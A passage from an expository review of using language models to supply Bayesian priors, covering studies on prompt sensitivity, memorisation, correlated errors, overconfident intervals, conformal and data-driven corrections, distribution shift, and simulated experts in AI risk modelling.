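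In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replace these weights with ones chosen to predict each observation from the others. They tested this on expected yearly losses from natural disasters in American counties, fitting on 20 counties and testing on 10. Under the original rule, one program got at least 99.8% of the weight for each kind of disaster. Under the new rule, the top program got 76% for hurricanes, 59% for inland floods and 67% for wildfires.

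The new rule did not noticeably improve the predictions. For wildfires, for example, the total log score on the test counties was −177.92 under the old rule and −177.90 under the new one. Spreading the weight across programs only shows that several remain plausible. Bhide and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether the new weights match the true uncertainty, which also depends on how varied the programs are.

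### Does the answer depend on how the analyst asks?

A given prior and dataset produce the same posterior however the analyst words the request. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested whether language models are as consistent. They gave models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a few points from an unknown curve and varied only how they asked for the rest of the curve.

One format used a separate query for each position, and the other had the model answer for all positions in one reply. The two formats produced different beliefs from the same data. Single replies gave smoother, more connected curves, but these matched the observed points and the stated type of curve less well. When the prompt warned that the data didn't determine the curve, the separate answers spread out where the data constrained the curve least. The warning had much less effect on the single replies.

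Requeima and colleagues got better predictions from chained answers, but they measured how probable the predictions made held-out data, whereas Lei and Cooper measured faithfulness to what the model had been told. Requeima and colleagues also used a new query for each answer in the chain, with the data sorted by distance from the point being predicted. An analyst who needs linked predictions for several doses might use a short chain of separate queries and check that the predictions still fit the observed points.

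Lei and Cooper also found that text works like a prior. Naming the right type of curve improved the predictions, and naming a wrong one made them worse. The physician's mistakes would therefore affect the result, as they would with an explicit prior, but the analyst would have no formula to check for them.

The order of the data mattered too. A Gaussian process reaches the same final belief whatever order the points arrive in, and it becomes steadily more certain as it sees more points from the same curve. The language models' confidence first fell and then recovered, and the order of the points changed when it was lowest. The models could also reach different final beliefs when the same points came in a different order. In a trial, the estimate would then depend on the order in which the analyst entered the patients' results.

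### What the analyst can no longer check

With an explicit prior, a facilitator can show the physician her 90% interval before the trial and tell her that her opinion will count as much as data from 20 patients. When a model predicts directly from her text, she has no such summary to approve before the trial. If the model predicts 0.45 after the trial, it may have given her opinion the weight she intended, or it may have not used her text at all and relied on what it learned in training about similar drugs. Running the model with and without her text shows how much the text changed the prediction, but not whether it changed for the reasons she gave.

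Conflicts between prior and data are also harder to notice. With a Beta(6,14) prior, the analyst could calculate how unlikely the trial's result was, whereas a language model returns only a compromise between the two. A company could simulate such conflicts in advance, as the FDA's draft guidance asks, but the results would hold only for that exact model and prompt. If the provider replaced the model before the real analysis, the analysis would rest on new assumptions that nobody had approved.

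The methods differ in how much of the prior an analyst can inspect. In *Large Language Bayes*, every program includes its priors in its code. Reading a thousand programs is impractical, but when one gets nearly all the weight, the analyst can read that one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's network returns a prior if it receives the statement without data, but only as a set of sample curves. The physician could look at 20 of them and reject the ones that never level off.

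When a language model predicts directly from text, the analyst can try to recover the prior by asking it the questions about hypothetical data that Kadane and colleagues asked experts. The analyst gives the model the physician's text and asks for the chance that the next patient responds, first without any data and then given the results of an imaginary trial. The less the answer changes, the more weight the model gives the physician's opinion.

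This works only if the model's answers are consistent. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the predictions for an unlimited series of patients never depend on the order of the results, some prior on the response rate would produce all of them. The analyst can therefore test the model by shuffling the imaginary patients and repeating the question. If the answers change with the order, the model has no single prior to recover.

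## How far can a language model's own numbers be trusted?

When a language model turns an expert's text into a prior, it adds numbers of its own. An analyst can check how good the model's numbers are by asking it for priors without the text and comparing them with data. In such tests, models usually get the direction of an effect right, but they are less reliable about its size and much worse at stating their uncertainty.

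### Directions and sizes

In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), Riegler, Hellton and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors on the coefficients of two regressions. One predicted heart disease from six measures, such as age and cholesterol, and the other predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. All three models gave the correct direction for every effect, for example that men have a higher risk of heart disease and that more water weakens concrete, but the sizes were often inaccurate. Their priors all implied that age raises the risk of heart disease far more than it did in the data. However, 46% of the people in that dataset had heart disease, so the sample may have been unusual and the priors may be accurate for people in general.

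In a larger test, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025, *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*) had GPT-4o predict the correlation for each of 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets, based on a description. GPT-4o got the sign right 79% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.26 on average, about half the error of an uninformed guess.

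The most thorough audit so far is *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, which Ran Zou and Yang Liu published in November 2026. In one part, they took three problems with known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, and worked out the correct coefficients. The prompt described each problem but not its formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, gave every irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero. For the relevant variables, it got the sign of every coefficient right but the sizes wrong.

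Experts' statements also often leave out effect sizes, as those about urinary infections in *AutoElicit* did, so the analyst still has to ask the expert for the sizes.

### Knowledge or memory?

Models may do well on a public dataset because they have seen it in training. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) showed models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column names, and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 recognised six, Gemini 1.5 Pro five and Llama 2 70B two. All three recognised the *Titanic* passenger list.

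Zou and Liu checked for this in two ways. First, they hid the names of the predictors and removed the description of the data. Claude Opus 4.7 then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary vague prior. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave means at or near zero. When Zou and Liu forbade zero, the signs were right only about half the time. The useful information therefore came from the names, but this test can't show whether the model understands the names or remembers published results.

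Second, they collected 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, a regression with Gemini's prior had a typical prediction error 5.8% lower than one with the best prior centred on zero. The model can't have memorised these sales, but it may have remembered how size and location affected New York prices in earlier years, which is legitimate knowledge for a prior.

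In another test, they kept the column names but shuffled the one-line descriptions, so that the two contradicted each other. In 17 of 28 problems, the prior hardly changed, so the model was relying on the names. If a physician explains that the column "response" records side effects in this trial, her explanation may not affect the prior, so renaming the column is safer.

### Why twenty answers are worth about one

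A model's repeated answers share mistakes, so averaging them adds little. Zou and Liu compared the errors in repeated answers, in answers to rephrased prompts, and in answers from Anthropic's and Google's models. The average correlations were mostly between 0.92 and 0.99. If the formula for a panel of experts applies, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 are as informative as 1.05 independent ones. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

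Multiplying the distributions from the 20 answers as if they were independent makes the combined prior narrower with each answer. On a diabetes dataset, the 90% intervals from one answer contained 76% of the coefficients, while the intervals from 20 multiplied answers contained 10%. *AutoElicit* avoids this by mixing its 100 answers instead. But Zou and Liu found, with 60 answers to 20 rephrasings, that mixing doesn't improve the prior's centre either.

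Much of the shared error arises because the models give the effect of each feature on its own, while a regression coefficient should give the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Suppose only age affects an outcome, and one standard deviation of age changes it by 0.5. Heavier patients in the trial also tend to be older, with a correlation of 0.8, so weight on its own will seem to have an effect of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. A model that gives 0.5 for age and 0.4 for weight predicts a change of 0.9 for a patient one standard deviation above average in both, when the right answer is 0.5.

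On the California housing data, this kind of mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error in the models' coefficients. Zou and Liu gave the model all the correlations between the features and told it to hold the other features fixed, but the error barely changed. Questions about whole patients, as in predictive elicitation, might avoid the mistake because the person answering never has to separate the effects.

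The evidence on shared errors comes mainly from one small model. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two main models, gave only three answers per dataset. Zou and Liu didn't test whether errors are as similar across several leading models.

### One clear gain and one clear loss

The benchmarks measure how much a model's prior improves predictions. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared error) after training on 20 cases. The baseline is the best of several priors centred on zero, some of which adjust their width to the data.

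| Dataset | Best prior centred on zero | Model's prior | Change in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 5.8% lower |
| California housing, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 | 3.2% lower |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.8% lower |
| California housing, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | 25% higher |

Gemini supplied the New York prior, and Claude supplied the others. The gain in New York shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The loss on real California prices came from a few extreme cases. On cases within the range of the training data, Claude's prior had the lowest error of all, so whether it helped there depends on how much the analyst cares about extreme cases.

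Priors from two language models can also have opposite effects on the same problem. In a test on breast cancer diagnosis, Claude's prior improved the predicted probabilities and Gemini's made them worse.

Zou and Liu then applied Gemini to 18 further datasets, selected by a rule written in advance. Its priors reduced the error on six of them, by 1.7% to 7.4%, raised it on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four datasets with higher error were artificial, and their descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated, so no reader could have done well on them. Even without those two, the increases in error were larger than the reductions.

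### Intervals that are far too narrow

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that a model could not recall a published figure. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval.

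The models' intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. At the top of that range, the models were roughly as overconfident as the human experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 10%. Letting models reason for longer widened their intervals but did not make them contain the true value significantly more often. On an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

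Web search didn't help overall. In a small trial with 25 questions per subject, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the sample was too small to be sure. None of the eleven models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

Gong and Castro Fernandez found one reason for the narrow intervals. When they asked GPT-4o for a mean and a standard deviation for each correlation, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases, whatever the variables were, and its 95% intervals contained the true correlation 49% of the time. It seems to have interpreted the standard deviation as how much a correlation would vary between samples of 100 people, which is about 0.1. Experts at GSK made a similar mistake about drug effects.

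Language models' priors are not always too narrow. Riegler and colleagues showed this by asking each model for two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one weakly informative. The table gives the average mismatch between each set and the estimates from the data alone. The measure penalises a prior for missing the estimate and for being needlessly wide, so lower is better.

| Model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
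| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

For heart disease, all three models put 60% to 65% confidence in their moderate set, but Claude's and Gemini's weak sets fit better. ChatGPT's moderate priors for concrete were much too narrow, and its weak priors were so wide that they gave almost no information. ChatGPT and Gemini centred their weak priors for heart disease on zero, although they had given the right directions for the effects in the moderate set. None of the priors improved predictions significantly, which Riegler and colleagues expected because both datasets were large.

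### Correcting intervals with known answers

Hobor and colleagues corrected the narrow intervals with conformal prediction, a method that measures how far a model's past intervals missed and widens the new ones to match. It needs questions with known answers, as Cooke's test for experts does. For each model and subject, they used 30% of the answers for this purpose, which is 30 questions if the model answered all 100:

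1. For each of the 30 questions, divide the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the model's interval.
2. For 95% coverage with 30 questions, take the largest of these ratios.
3. For a new question, multiply the width of the model's interval by that ratio, and extend the new interval by the result on each side of the estimate.

Suppose a model estimates that 18% of adults have some condition, with an interval from 15% to 21%, which is 6 points wide. If the largest ratio was 3, the corrected interval extends 3 × 6 = 18 points each way, from 0% to 36%.

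This works because the new question is of the same kind as the 30 old ones, so each of the 31 is equally likely to have the largest ratio. The chance that the new question has it is 1 in 31, or about 3%. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the model's distribution or on why the model is overconfident.

The corrected intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time for most models and subjects. The ratios were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but their formula applies the ratio on both sides, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide. Such a correction removes most of a prior's weight. If a prior for a response rate carries as much information as data from 200 patients, making it six times as wide reduces that to about 5 patients.

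They recommend at least 15 known answers per model and subject. By the same reasoning, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19, because with fewer, the chance that the new question has the largest ratio is above 5%.

The guarantee covers only questions similar to those used for calibration, and questions about a new drug may not be similar enough. An analyst could calibrate a model on past trials of similar drugs, but the results of those trials may be in its training data. Its errors on them would then be smaller than on the new drug, and the corrected intervals would still be too narrow.

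Gong and Castro Fernandez also tested against known answers. They stopped asking GPT-4o for a standard deviation and read its distribution from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, much as *LLM Processes* does. They then spread out every answer by the same amount, a standard deviation of 0.4, chosen using 300 other correlations. The 95% intervals now contained the truth 89% of the time. But a flat prior over all possible correlations reached 92%, so coverage alone doesn't show that a prior is useful. The better evidence is that the corrected prior typically gave the true correlation about 1.5 times the density the flat prior did.

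### Letting the data set the width

If there are no known answers to check the language model against, the analyst can keep the centre of its prior, ignore its stated uncertainty and use the data at hand to set the width. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* offers this as its main remedy.

Write m for the model's centre, z for the estimate from the data alone, and s for the standard error of z. If the prior has a standard deviation of τ, the gap between z and m should have a variance of τ² + s². The method chooses the τ that makes the observed gap most probable:

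$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ (z-m)^2 - s^2\right)$$

The estimate then moves a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the way from m to z. Suppose the model's estimate of a coefficient is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data have a standard error of 0.2. The table shows three possible results.

| Estimate from the data alone | Width set by the data | Final estimate | Final estimate with the model's own width of 0.1 |
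| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | −0.46 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the data clearly contradict the model. With the model's own prior width, the final estimate still has the wrong sign. When the width is estimated from the data instead, the prior has almost no influence.

In the first row, the data are close to the model's centre, so the method sets the width to zero and the posterior has no uncertainty, although one small gap is poor evidence that the model is exactly right. With several coefficients, the method sets one width from all the gaps together, which is more reliable but doesn't solve the problem. In Zou and Liu's tests with 20 cases, the 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the coefficients, compared with 60% to 81% with the model's own widths. This remedy alone isn't enough for an analyst who needs a reliable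 interval as well as a good estimate. The width also depends on the data, so an expert can't approve it before the trial.

Setting the prior's width from the data limits the damage from a bad centre. Zou and Liu tested this with randomly drawn coefficients, so that any knowledge of the subject would mislead the model. With the model's own widths, its prior predicted worse than a vague prior by 0.095 on a logarithmic score. Setting the width from the data cut this loss to 0.023, and the method did no worse than an even vaguer prior. On the worst of the first six external datasets, it cut the increase in error from 17.5% to 4.3%. The model's own widths did better on the three benchmarks where its centre was good, but only by 0.5% to 2.5%.

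A safer variant mixes the model's prior with a vague one and uses the data to adjust the weight on each. Across the 18 external datasets, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best prior. A simpler rule, which accepted or rejected the model's prior outright, was up to 13.9% worse than the best prior because it accepted some harmful priors.

### When the population changes

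A prior could be especially valuable when the people in the data differ from those the analyst wants to predict for, because the data can't show which relationships hold in both groups. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer tested this in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (October 2026). For example, they trained on heart patients in Cleveland and predicted for patients in Hungary and Switzerland, and trained on cancer deaths in counties of the American South and predicted for the rest of the country. They tested six models, each with and without extra reasoning. To decide how much weight to give the prior, they held out parts of the training data.

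The priors helped on four of five datasets. The average error fell by up to 7.9% for house prices and 2.4% for cancer deaths. On the fifth dataset, which had 27,000 training cases, the prior's weight, set using held-out data, was almost zero, and the prior made no practical difference. Only the gain on cancer deaths was specific to the new population. In a single run, the prior reduced the error by 3.9% for that population, compared with 0.1% for counties like those in the training data. On the other three datasets where the prior helped, it helped at least as much on the original population, so it was mainly making up for a small sample.

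Langseth and colleagues' prompts included hints about some of the directions, for instance that glucose and, to a lesser degree, body mass index raise the risk of diabetes. The researchers then attached the prior's values to the wrong predictors or flipped their signs at random. The real prior beat these corrupted versions in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the directions mattered. The researchers didn't run the prompts without hints, so it is unclear how much the models contributed. The result is mildly encouraging for written elicitation, because the effect sizes the models added to the hints were workable.

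The results also varied widely with the model and the type of prior. On house prices, the 48 combinations ranged from 2.3% worse than no informative prior to 11.2% better, and on every dataset at least one combination was worse than no informative prior. Choosing the combination that did best on held-out training data improved results on house prices by only 2.7%. Agreement among a model's answers was also not a reliable sign of certainty. One model gave exactly the same value in all 50 answers for four of the eleven house-price predictors, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected stable knowledge or memorization of a famous dataset.

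### Simulated experts

Some researchers have a language model play the expert. Selby and colleagues compared the models' priors for the typical size of effects and correlations in psychology with priors that six psychology researchers had given for their own fields by the histogram method. Most models centred the effect size on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, but GPT-4 centred it on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. All except GPT-4's were U-shaped, which GSK's facilitators recognised as a sign that an expert's answers had gone wrong. Telling a model to play an expert in a different branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

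Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so the comparison doesn't show which estimates were closer. A second test had known answers. The models gave priors for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and Selby and colleagues found that in many cases an analyst could do better with two days of real weather records. The models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier.

Language models are already being tried as simulated experts for estimating the risks of AI itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a framework that breaks a threat such as a cyberattack into steps. Experts estimate how much an AI system would raise the probability of success at each step, and the analyst fits beta distributions to their answers and simulates the total harm. To cover more scenarios, the framework's developers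 have experimented with replacing some human experts with language models, including in a set of risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Shared errors are particularly harmful in such a chain. Suppose an attack has five steps and each step's estimated probability is off by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are in random directions, they partly cancel and the final probability is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but if all five estimates are too high, it is off by a factor of about 2.5. Ten simulated experts who make the same mistake would agree on the wrong number, and their agreement would make it look well supported.

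The corrections described above are also hard to apply here because few attacks have both a known outcome and a known contribution from AI. Jackson and colleagues note that common vulnerability records usually don't mention AI's role. Human experts also struggle to give informed estimates without such data. Having people estimate some of the same steps would at least show where a simulated panel's estimates differ from theirs, though not which are right.
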